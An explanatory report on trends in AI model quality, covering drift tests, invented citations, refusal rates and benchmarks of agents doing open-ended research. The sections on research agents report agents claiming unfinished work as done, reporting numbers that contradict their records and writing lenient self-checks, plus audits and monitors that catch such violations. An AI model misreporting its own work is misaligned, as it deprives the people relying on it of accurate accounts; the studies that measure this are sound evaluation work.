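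New visitors were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Seeing a strong model did not make people harsher on their next vote. This suggests standards rise gradually as people get used to better AI, though the researchers had no record of what other AI systems the voters had been using. The models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 should score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%).

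The main weakness is that the records don't include the prompts. Two questions with the same difficulty label can differ a lot, and people may have learned to ask harder ones. The researchers calculate that, under a standard assumption, unmeasured features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole rise. If they assume instead that prompts could explain more, and that both kinds of feature matter equally, the rise shrinks to 0.98 points a month. Harder prompts could therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not all.

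The data also stop in August 2024, just before the first reasoning models and well before people used agents for hours at a time. At 1.71 points a month, the share of "both are bad" votes would go from 17% to 100% in about four years, so the rise must slow at some point. The study can't show whether it had slowed by 2026. Its voters were volunteers who enjoy comparing chatbots, and they judged conversations rather than long pieces of work.

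The study is not grounds for dismissing a particular complaint, because it deliberately excluded services that a company can change without notice. Rising standards can also hide a real fault, because when dissatisfaction is already growing, the first reports of the fault look like part of that trend. Anthropic describes this difficulty in both of its accounts, where early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

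### Decline within a conversation

A model's answers can also get worse as a conversation gets longer, even though nobody has changed the model or the service. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a Codex session nearly fills this window, the software has the model summarise the conversation, clears everything else and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, happens repeatedly in a long session, so the model may end up working from a summary of a summary.

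According to Tibo, the team's tests confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session grows. To see why, suppose each summary keeps 90% of the details that matter. After five compactions, the model has only 59% of the original details. One of the lost details might be that the analysis should exclude patients under 18.

The share of Codex sessions that used compaction was also rising, so the average session could get worse while the model stayed the same. Something similar can happen to one person who gives an agent small jobs in the first week and a whole project in the second month. OpenAI improved how it handles repeated summaries and advised users to keep conversations short and start new ones when possible. Users can also quickly check whether a conversation's length was the problem by asking the same question in a new one.

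### A fair test of drift

A convincing test of drift needs a fixed set of prompts, scored the same way at both dates. The correct answers must vary, because a test that only asks whether prime numbers are prime can't distinguish ability from a habit of saying "yes". The tester should record the exact model version, keep the temperature, reasoning effort, system prompt and tools the same, and start a new conversation for each prompt. To test the service as users get it, the tester should instead leave the company's default settings in place and record them.

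It also helps to run the prompts through both the app and the programming interface. In spring 2026, if scores had fallen only in Claude Code, that would have suggested that its harness was the cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list prompt sensitivity as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, because a score may reflect the wording of a question as much as the model. A tester can guard against this by asking each question in several ways. If accuracy falls with the old wording but not with a new one, the model's behaviour has changed but probably not its ability.

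When people do the scoring, their standards may rise between the two dates. The tester can save the first set of answers and have someone score both sets together without knowing which date each answer came from. Zihan Chen and colleagues found that a related correction worked on Chatbot Arena. They estimated each month's shift from votes that didn't involve a given model and subtracted it from the votes that did. Across 18 models, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

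Running the same version of a model twice shows how much its answers vary by chance. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of survey questions in June than in March. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the change.

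The number of prompts matters as well. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two periods, the number of independent prompts needed in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680.

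| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Prompts needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 60 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 680 |
| 88% | about 3,800 |
| 89.3% | about 28,000 |

Twenty prompts would reveal a collapse like the one on the 500 primes, but they would detect a five-point fall in accuracy less than one time in ten. Even if nothing had changed, a model that is right 90% of the time would get at least two fewer answers right on the second run about one time in five. Asking the same 20 prompts 34 times gives 680 answers, but they are not independent, because a model that gets a prompt wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

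Using the same prompts in both periods can reduce the number needed, because the tester can look only at those whose result changed. If 9% of all the prompts go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by five points, and about 400 prompts are enough to detect the drop.

The last row of the table corresponds to Anthropic's routing fault in early August 2025, which affected 0.8% of requests. If every affected request had produced a wrong answer, a model's accuracy would have dropped from 90% to 89.3%. Detecting that drop takes about 28,000 prompts in each period. During one hour on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests, and roughly 100 prompts would have been enough, but only if someone had run them in that hour.

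## Whether false facts and invented references are becoming rarer

Newer models invent references much less often than models did in 2023, but published papers contain more invented references every year. Good evidence supports both trends. The evidence on false statements in general is more mixed, because some models now decline many questions they would once have answered wrongly, while others still guess.

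### Fifty findings, tested again

The broadest evidence of improvement comes from Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They are Owen Queen, whose name UA.News misspelled as Quinn, and James Zou, who also worked on the 2023 study of drift in GPT-4. They chose 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the tests on 20 models from eight developers, the oldest from July 2024 and the newest from September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line to the results by release date, then compared its end point with the original paper:

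e = effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as ever, and an e of 0 means it has disappeared. A finding counts as "expired" if e is 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing references, miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
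| Weakened | 17 (34%) | False statements in niche subjects, made-up names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Preferring the model's own text, praising what the user already likes, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

According to UA.News, the faults that disappeared lasted an average of about 16 months after publication. One of them, a tendency to overcomplicate simple arithmetic, lasted only six weeks.

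In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the works did not exist. Given the same prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still do.

This finding could count as "expired" even if the trend line still had models inventing 11% of references, a fifth of 55%. A student who took 40 references from such a model would get about four fakes. The two models that Queen and Zou name seem to do far better, but a trend line across 20 models is a poor guide to the particular one a student is using.

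AI systems' tendency to make false statements about niche subjects has weakened but not disappeared, and research consists largely of niche subjects. The sample may also make faults in general look shorter-lived than they are. Developers probably know about the most widely cited faults and train against them, but they don't do this for faults that no well-known paper describes.

Two of the three growing tendencies are a problem for research because they produce no false fact that a reader could look up. If a laboratory asks a model to write a summary and then to choose between that summary and a colleague's, the model is now more likely to pick its own. If a student mentions that she likes a hypothesis before asking for an opinion, the model is also more likely to tell her it is good. The third tendency, producing uneven random numbers, is easier to avoid because a model can write a line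 of code that calls a proper random-number generator.

Queen and Zou published their results on a website on November 2, 2026, without peer review. In a blog post about the work, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) thinks that months of review would probably have made the findings stale. That is a reasonable defence of publishing quickly, but reviewers might have questioned the one-fifth threshold or the use of a single trend line for models of very different sizes.

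### Filling one particular gap

Two months earlier, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had reported a much worse result on references. The team, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and removed one reference from each. They asked each model to supply the missing reference in full, with its title, authors, journal, year and the number that identifies it in a database. The models could not search the web. The researchers then used software to look for every title in four large indexes and checked the near matches by hand.

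In one preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, 55.4% of 24,518 responses gave a title that matched no paper, and only 14.9% were right in every detail.

The average covers a very mixed group of models. The oldest dates from March 2023, and the smallest did very badly, with Ministral 3B, from the French company Mistral, inventing 98.4% of its references. The five models from 2026 invented 35.3%, which implies roughly 60% for the other 21. The newer models were therefore better here too, but Topaz and colleagues note that their training data also run later, and a model can't reproduce a reference to a paper published after its training ended.

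Even so, 35.3% is much more often than "rarely". The task may partly explain the difference. A model that writes a literature review can choose to cite only famous works, but in the biomedical test it had to find support for one particular statement. For 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed from the published paper was already fake, so there may be no real paper that fits. The prompt also asked for a complete reference, which pushes a model to produce one. The newest model in this test came out in May 2026, four months before the newest models that Queen and Zou used.

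The rate at which current models invent references depends on the request, so neither figure applies to every case. Someone who asks for the main papers on a large subject will probably see few fakes, but someone who wants a citation to support a sentence they have already written should expect more.

A reference can also name a real paper and still be wrong. The table gives results for four of the models. The second column counts references whose title and identifier both lead to the same real paper. GPT-4o's figure in the last column is an upper limit calculated from the other two columns.

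| Model | Real paper, working identifier | Authors right, among those | Everything right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% | at most about 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |

The share of completely correct references more than tripled from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. The two Claude models found real papers equally often, but Sonnet 4.5 usually got the authors wrong. Across all the models, the typical mistake was to give the right first author and make up the other authors. Journals and years were nearly always right. Checking only that a paper exists would therefore miss the most common error in references to real papers.

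Some responses paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated work. One model gave the exact title of a heart study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

Web access ought to help, since models can look papers up instead of relying on memory. But when economists asked models with web access about topics in economics in spring 2025, the models kept inventing citations, according to *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025). That test is well over a year old, so it is weak evidence about current search tools. Topaz and colleagues still expect retrieval to reduce the problem, provided that the software copies the whole record from the database instead of leaving the model to fill in the authors.

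### More fakes in print

Topaz started looking into fake citations after an AI app he used to polish one of his papers inserted one, he told CBS News in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. It got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed.

His team then audited 2.5 million papers dated from January 2023 to February 18, 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Out of 97.1 million references, the team found 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. The Lancet published the results as a letter in May 2026. In October the team published a similar audit of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing, which Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical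 problem* (2026) describes. Two experts reviewed 400 of the references flagged in that second audit and confirmed 85.8% as fakes.

| Period | Biomedical papers with a fake reference | Science, engineering and computing papers with one |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

The biomedical rates come from Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The share of papers with fake references rose about tenfold. The number of fake references per paper rose even more, by more than twelvefold, because affected papers also had more of them on average.

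Most affected papers have only one or two fake references, which suggests the authors took them from a chatbot and didn't look them up. But in the science and engineering audit, 27 of the 619 affected papers contained more than a third of all the fakes.

The audits can't show what caused the increase. Besides careless use of AI, the biomedical team mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, as possible causes. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports the argument for blaming language models. The rate was flat through 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024, and papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so that delay alone would put the start of the rise at about mid-2023. Researchers would have to have adopted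 the tools gradually to explain the remaining year. That seems likely enough, but needing this extra assumption makes the timing weaker evidence.

Nobody knows the true number of fakes to within a factor of ten. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates 8,140 invented citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found there over more than three years in the Lancet audit. That is 0.27% of references, about twenty times the audit's rate for the end of 2025, which works out at about 0.013%. One reason for the gap is that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier. They also tested how many of their flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes they had missed. The higher estimate is based on references that match no known work, which can include real but obscure ones. The same paper estimates 146,932 invented citations across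 four archives in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

Both methods show a rise, which matters more than the level for judging the direction of change. The results also reflect different models from the ones Queen and Zou tested. With a delay of 100 to 200 days, papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026 were submitted between about mid-June and early November 2025. They can't have been written with any model from 2026, and some were probably written with free or outdated ones. Topaz similarly told Nature that the rise probably reflects wider use of language models, including older ones.

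### How the rate can fall while the count rises

The number of invented references in print depends on how many references authors take from models, how often the models invent them, and how many fakes someone catches before publication:

fakes in print = n × e × (1 − c)

Here n is the number of references that authors take from models, e is the share of those that the models invent, and c is the share of invented references that someone catches. In this hypothetical example, a field publishes the same number of papers in both years.

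| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| References from models (n) | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Share that models invent (e) | 50% | 10% |
| Fakes in manuscripts | 500 | 4,000 |
| Share that someone catches (c) | 90% | 90% |
| Fakes in print | 50 | 400 |

The number of fake references in print rose eightfold even though the models became five times as reliable, because authors took 40 times as many references from them. Use of language models has certainly grown. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing help from one.

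The share of fakes that someone catches may also change. An author who finds that half of a chatbot's references are fake will check every one, or stop asking it for references. If only one in ten is fake, the first few will probably all be real, and the author may stop checking. If c falls from 90% to 80% in the later year, the number of fakes in print doubles to 800. Nobody seems to have measured this effect on references, but it would help explain the size of the increase. If models invented references a fifth as often and fakes in print still rose twelvefold, n × (1 − c) would have to rise sixtyfold. Growing use alone could account for that, but such a large rise is easier to believe if people also check less.

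Fake references also accumulate because journals rarely remove them. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. A list of known fakes would not stop new ones. When Topaz and colleagues gave models the 50 passages that had once contained a fake reference, the models usually invented a different one. Checking each reference against a database before publication would work better, and software can do most of the checking.

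### Wrong answers and refusals

Results on short factual questions are harder to compare between generations because models differ so much in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's PersonQA results from April 2025, in which o3 hallucinated more than o1, also cover o4-mini. The "Right" and "Wrong" columns below are OpenAI's figures. The other columns are calculated from these, assuming the models declined all the remaining questions.

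| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong share of answers given | Wrong share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

o4-mini gave even more wrong answers than o3. Journalists and researchers often cite these figures as proof that hallucination is getting worse. They describe one company's models over a few months, and o4-mini was a small, cheap model that knew less to begin with.

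Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, released that August, made fewer false statements of several kinds, including fake citations. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Nature that the improvements were good but small, and that GPT still didn't say "I don't know" often enough. Most benchmarks give no credit for saying it, but GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more often than o4-mini.

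The last column of the table uses the same definition as the hallucination rate Artificial Analysis publishes for its AA-Omniscience test. By that measure o3 is worse than o4-mini, although o3 was right far more often and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

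The rate therefore measures how willing a model is to decline to answer. Gemini 4 Argon's 4%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5, is a real advantage for anyone whom a wrong answer would harm, but it doesn't show that Argon knows more. If Argon knew the answers to 57% of the questions, as GPT-5.5 did, it would answer fewer than 2 in 100 wrongly, compared with about 37 for GPT-5.5.

Topaz and colleagues' test shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of its responses, compared with fewer than 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

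| Measure | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, among all responses | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Invented, among references supplied | 21.3% | about 13% |
| Invented, among responses that either invented or declined | 16% | over 81% |

Opus 4.8 looks slightly better on the first measure, clearly worse on the second and far better on the third. The second measure is the most useful to someone who wonders whether a reference they have just received is real. The first is more useful to someone choosing a model for colleagues who never check their references.

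Opus 4.8 isn't simply an improvement on Opus 4.6, because it supplied far fewer usable references. Opus 4.6 gave a real paper with a working identifier 77.6% of the time. Opus 4.8 did so at most about 38% of the time, since it declined over half the requests and invented references for another tenth. A researcher who checks every reference anyway would therefore get twice as many usable ones from Opus 4.6. Most other models rarely declined, so the better results of recent models in this test came mainly from recalling more papers.

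### Judging whether a hypothesis held up

Researchers at Washington State University asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses from published papers. ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025.

Someone who tosses a coin will get half of such questions right. To allow for that, one can measure how far a score has moved from 50% towards 100%:

(0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60

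On this scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 2024 score is 0.53, so ChatGPT improved a little. Even that gain is uncertain, because detecting a rise from 76.5% to 80% takes about 2,200 independent questions in each year, by the formula in the discussion of drift. Using the same hypotheses in both years reduces the number needed, by an amount that depends on how many verdicts changed.

The correction is probably also too generous. ChatGPT was weak at recognising false hypotheses, and authors mostly publish hypotheses that their data supported. If 80% of the hypotheses in a test are true, a model that always answers "supported" will score 80% without evaluating any of them, just as a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100% on the 500 primes in the first GPT-4 study.

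A less extreme hypothetical model might recognise 95% of the true hypotheses and 20% of the false ones. It would also score 80% on that mixture. If half the hypotheses were false, it would score 57.5%, the average of the two rates, and the correction would give 0.15 instead of 0.60. A researcher who wants to weed out bad ideas needs the figure for false hypotheses, because those are the ones that a model that tends to say yes gets wrong.

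When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question ten times, its answers were consistent only 73% of the time. Someone who asks once can't tell whether the verdict would change on the next attempt. Asking several times takes little effort and exposes unstable verdicts, though a model can also give the same wrong answer all ten times.

The Washington State researchers used free versions of ChatGPT, which were weaker than the best models available at the time. Their results reflect the tools many students and researchers used in those two years, but they don't show how well a leading model from late 2026 would do on the same 719 hypotheses.

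## Whether test scores carry over to open-ended research

AI has improved fastest on benchmarks where software can quickly check whether an answer is right. Much of research can't be checked this way. Someone studying why a drug helps one group of patients and not another has to choose the experiments, work out whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the test was weak, and judge when the evidence is good enough to publish. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan hold that agents improve where success is easy to verify but lack judgment where it isn't. If they are right, rising benchmark scores are weak evidence about how soon an agent could run a study by itself. They call their findings tentative in AI as Normal Technology. They also expect quick near-term progress on goals that software can measure, such as making AI systems faster and cheaper to run.

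### Two unpublished papers

Open-ended research is hard to grade because nobody has a reference answer, and peer review is an unreliable substitute. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

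Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main research question of a paper that was not yet public. The paper's authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not have memorised the findings or looked them up, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

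They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting shifts in the data given to one kind of model for tables. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 of credits for its own use, further credits for running experiments, web access, and several AI tools that could review its drafts.

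The authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, repairing faulty machines, running hundreds of experiments and compiling complete papers almost without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own, but the agents struggled once those hypotheses ran into difficulties. The researchers traced this to five failings that they found in the logs.

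| Failing | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment about what is publishable | Rejected good hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data |
| Uncreative responses to weaknesses | Answered criticism of the research design by adding caveats and narrowing their claims |
| Failure to backtrack | One agent discarded six approaches in 14 hours, then never tried a new one, with over 100 hours left |
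| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half of their credits unspent, and finished early with papers that their own AI reviewer rejected |
| Drift from instructions | One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five; both broke the nine-page limit |

The agent working on tables shows how several of these combine. After six signals inside the model failed to reveal a shift in the data, it wrote a paper concluding that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The failure of six signals doesn't show that every other signal would fail, and a careful researcher would have reported the result as inconclusive or kept looking.

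Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, which could have affected how they designed the test. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged the negative results. None of this is likely to have reversed the verdicts, since the agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance.

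The harness could also have been at fault. It crashed 14 times during one run and five times during the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. So the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol found a data set with a real shift, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial ones. But Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, left nearly 100 hours unused, and made no new contribution.

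### Fifteen follow-up problems

The shadow evaluations describe what two models could do in mid-2026, so they can't show whether agents are getting better at open-ended work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, can give at least a rough indication. It asked ten scientists, nearly all with present or past posts at US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half ask for a method that beats an existing one. The rest are exploratory, and the agent has to decide what experiment would answer a question such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

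Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, substantial computing power, and as much time as it wanted. If it stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times. It also received every requirement in advance. A submission had to meet three conditions:

- Integrity: the paper's claims match the work that the agent did and recorded.
- Completeness: the paper, code and records include everything the scientist required.
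- Sufficiency: the work meets the standard the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, which gave 135 submissions. None met all three conditions. Of the 135, 114 failed the integrity check, only one was complete, and none was sufficient. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not finished. Many had more than one of these faults.

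Some of the false claims came from careless checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program launched them at only one. The agent then wrote a script to confirm that every experiment had finished, but the script checked only the list of launched experiments, not the original plan. It reported 41 out of 41, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking of this kind in 58. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and noted this instead of fixing it, much as Opus 4.8 had added caveats in the shadow evaluations.

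### Newer agents compared with older ones

The differences between agents are better evidence of the direction of change than the result that no submission passed, which has had the most attention. In the table below, the second and third columns count papers out of 15. The last two columns show the share of individual criteria each agent met, and "scientist's criteria" covers both completeness and sufficiency.

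| Agent | Passed integrity | Claimed unfinished work | Integrity criteria met | Scientist's criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 9 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
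| Kimi K3 | 0 | 12 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, compared with six for its predecessor, Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four of 15, compared with none for Opus 5. With so few papers, chance alone would produce gaps this large about one time in seven for the OpenAI pair and one in ten for the Anthropic pair. The individual integrity criteria are better evidence, because each agent was checked against more than 250 of them across its papers. Opus 5.5's failure rate on these criteria was under a quarter of Opus 5's, and Astra's was about a fifth of Sol's. Both companies' newest models therefore report their own work much more accurately than the models they replaced.

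Opus 5, by contrast, met more of the scientists' criteria than Opus 4.8 but fewer of the integrity criteria. It also reported unfinished work as done in two more papers than Opus 4.8 did. The drop in integrity criteria met is small and could be noise. If it is real, it fits critics' worry that newer models do more work but describe it less accurately.

General benchmark scores seem to predict how much work an agent will complete, but they seem to reveal little about whether its report can be trusted. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 162.5 and 161.1, and they met similar shares of the scientists' criteria. But Fable 5 passed the integrity check on no papers, while Sol passed it on six. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and each ran in its own company's harness.

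### A strict rule and an AI judge

An agent passes a condition only if it meets every criterion in it, which makes the results look more extreme than the underlying performance. Each paper has about 18 integrity criteria, and small failure rates add up across them as they do across the steps of a long analysis. If failures were independent, an agent that met 98% of the criteria would pass the whole check 70% of the time, while one that met 89% would pass only 12% of the time. Sol met 89% and passed 40% of its papers, so its failures were concentrated in some papers. The other two conditions have roughly 60 criteria between them, and if failures were independent, an agent that met 99% of those would still miss at least one on nearly half its papers.

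Lee and colleagues also report results under a more lenient rule, which requires only 90% of the criteria in a condition. Under this rule, Astra passes integrity on 13 papers and Sol and Opus 5.5 pass on nine each, but the other six agents still pass on none. On sufficiency, Astra passes four, Sol and Opus 5.5 three each, and Fable 5 two. So some of the failures under the strict rule were near misses. Many of the completeness failures also involved records, such as a missing plan that the agent should have written before running its tests. Others were more serious, since 83 of the 135 submissions missed the scientific targets themselves.

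No human researchers took the test, so nobody knows how many human papers would pass it, though some certainly would not. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a re-analysis of the same submissions, cites a check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers, which found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers.

The choice of judge is a more obvious problem. GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own, and language models tend to prefer their own text. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions. Opus 5.5 was more lenient, passing 12 on integrity where Astra had passed six. But it ranked the companies in the same order as Astra, with the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest by a wide margin. So the count of 114 failures depends partly on the judge, but a preference for Astra's own work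 probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's agents did best.

The scientists who had set the problems also read some of the papers, without knowing which agent had written them. The automatic grader agreed with all 41 of their judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. It agreed with about 80% of the weaknesses they would raise as reviewers, counting only those its criteria covered, and with 69% of their judgments on scientific quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had led to the new method, while the grader had given the paper credit for citing and comparing the right methods.

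This supports the grading on the points it was designed for, but offers much less support for its judgment of whether a paper is good science. The scientists read only papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol, so they could not confirm the high marks given to Astra and Opus 5.5, on which the evidence of improvement depends.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Most of the false numbers were not invented, although people often describe failures of this kind as fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and looked for their sources in the agents' files. They excluded settings and other numbers that weren't results, which left 211. The files supported 158 of these. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only six did not appear as results. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate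 that 81% of unsupported numbers are real numbers in the wrong place.

In one case, an agent reported that its new method reached an accuracy of 0.9992, but that was the accuracy of the older method it was supposed to beat. In another, a reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Even the six numbers with no source may not be made up, because an agent can calculate a number while writing and never save it.

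The distinction matters mainly for finding the errors. A reader who checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files will accept about nine out of ten misplaced ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote software that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. If C is the set of words in the paper and E the set of labels in the file, the score is

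s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

|C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words across both. With five words in the paper, four labels in the file and three in common, the score is 3 / (√6 × √5), or about 0.55. The software requires at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with ten slightly altered values, and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. However, it misses most of the numbers that have a proper source, so failing to certify a number is not evidence that the number is wrong.

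The software uses no language model, so it cannot favour a company's style of writing. It certified 76% of Astra's numbers, 63% of Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. These results support the judge's ratings of the OpenAI models but cast some doubt on its rating of Opus 5.5, which was about as high as Sol's even though the software certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge checks only two or three numerical criteria per paper, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesise that Opus 5.5 gets its headline figures right but is careless with the rest.

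Some of the gap may arise because Astra's files are tidier, which would make its sources easier for the software to find. The researchers argue that the software recognises properly sourced numbers at the same rate for every agent, about half in their sample. But at that rate it could have certified at most about half of Astra's numbers, and it certified 76%, so its rate for Astra must be higher.

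False descriptions of the work are a separate problem. The judge noted one paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. In both cases the agent overstated work it had mostly done. Agents failed the criteria aimed at outright cheating, such as typing in a result and presenting it as calculated, only about 1% of the time.

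Misreporting was also common in other studies, though they used different ways of counting it. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) used AI auditors to search the logs of 300 agent runs for 14 kinds of violation. The auditors found at least one violation in 299 of the runs, and an average of 13 per run. Of these violations, 57.6% were misreported work or inflated claims about the contribution. In a separate set of runs, 87% of the auditors' findings agreed with human experts' judgments. When an auditor monitored agents as they worked and told them about violations, the average number left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4.

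Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that their agents hid or misrepresented results to support a more attractive conclusion. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The agents used Opus 4.8, the same model that failed the integrity check on all 15 follow-up papers. The two results are compatible because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception that made the conclusion more attractive, while the integrity check also counts any mismatch between the paper and the records, such as a wrong number of repetitions.

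### Mathematics

The best evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's view comes from mathematics, where AI has moved from set problems to unanswered questions. An earlier claim of this kind was wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

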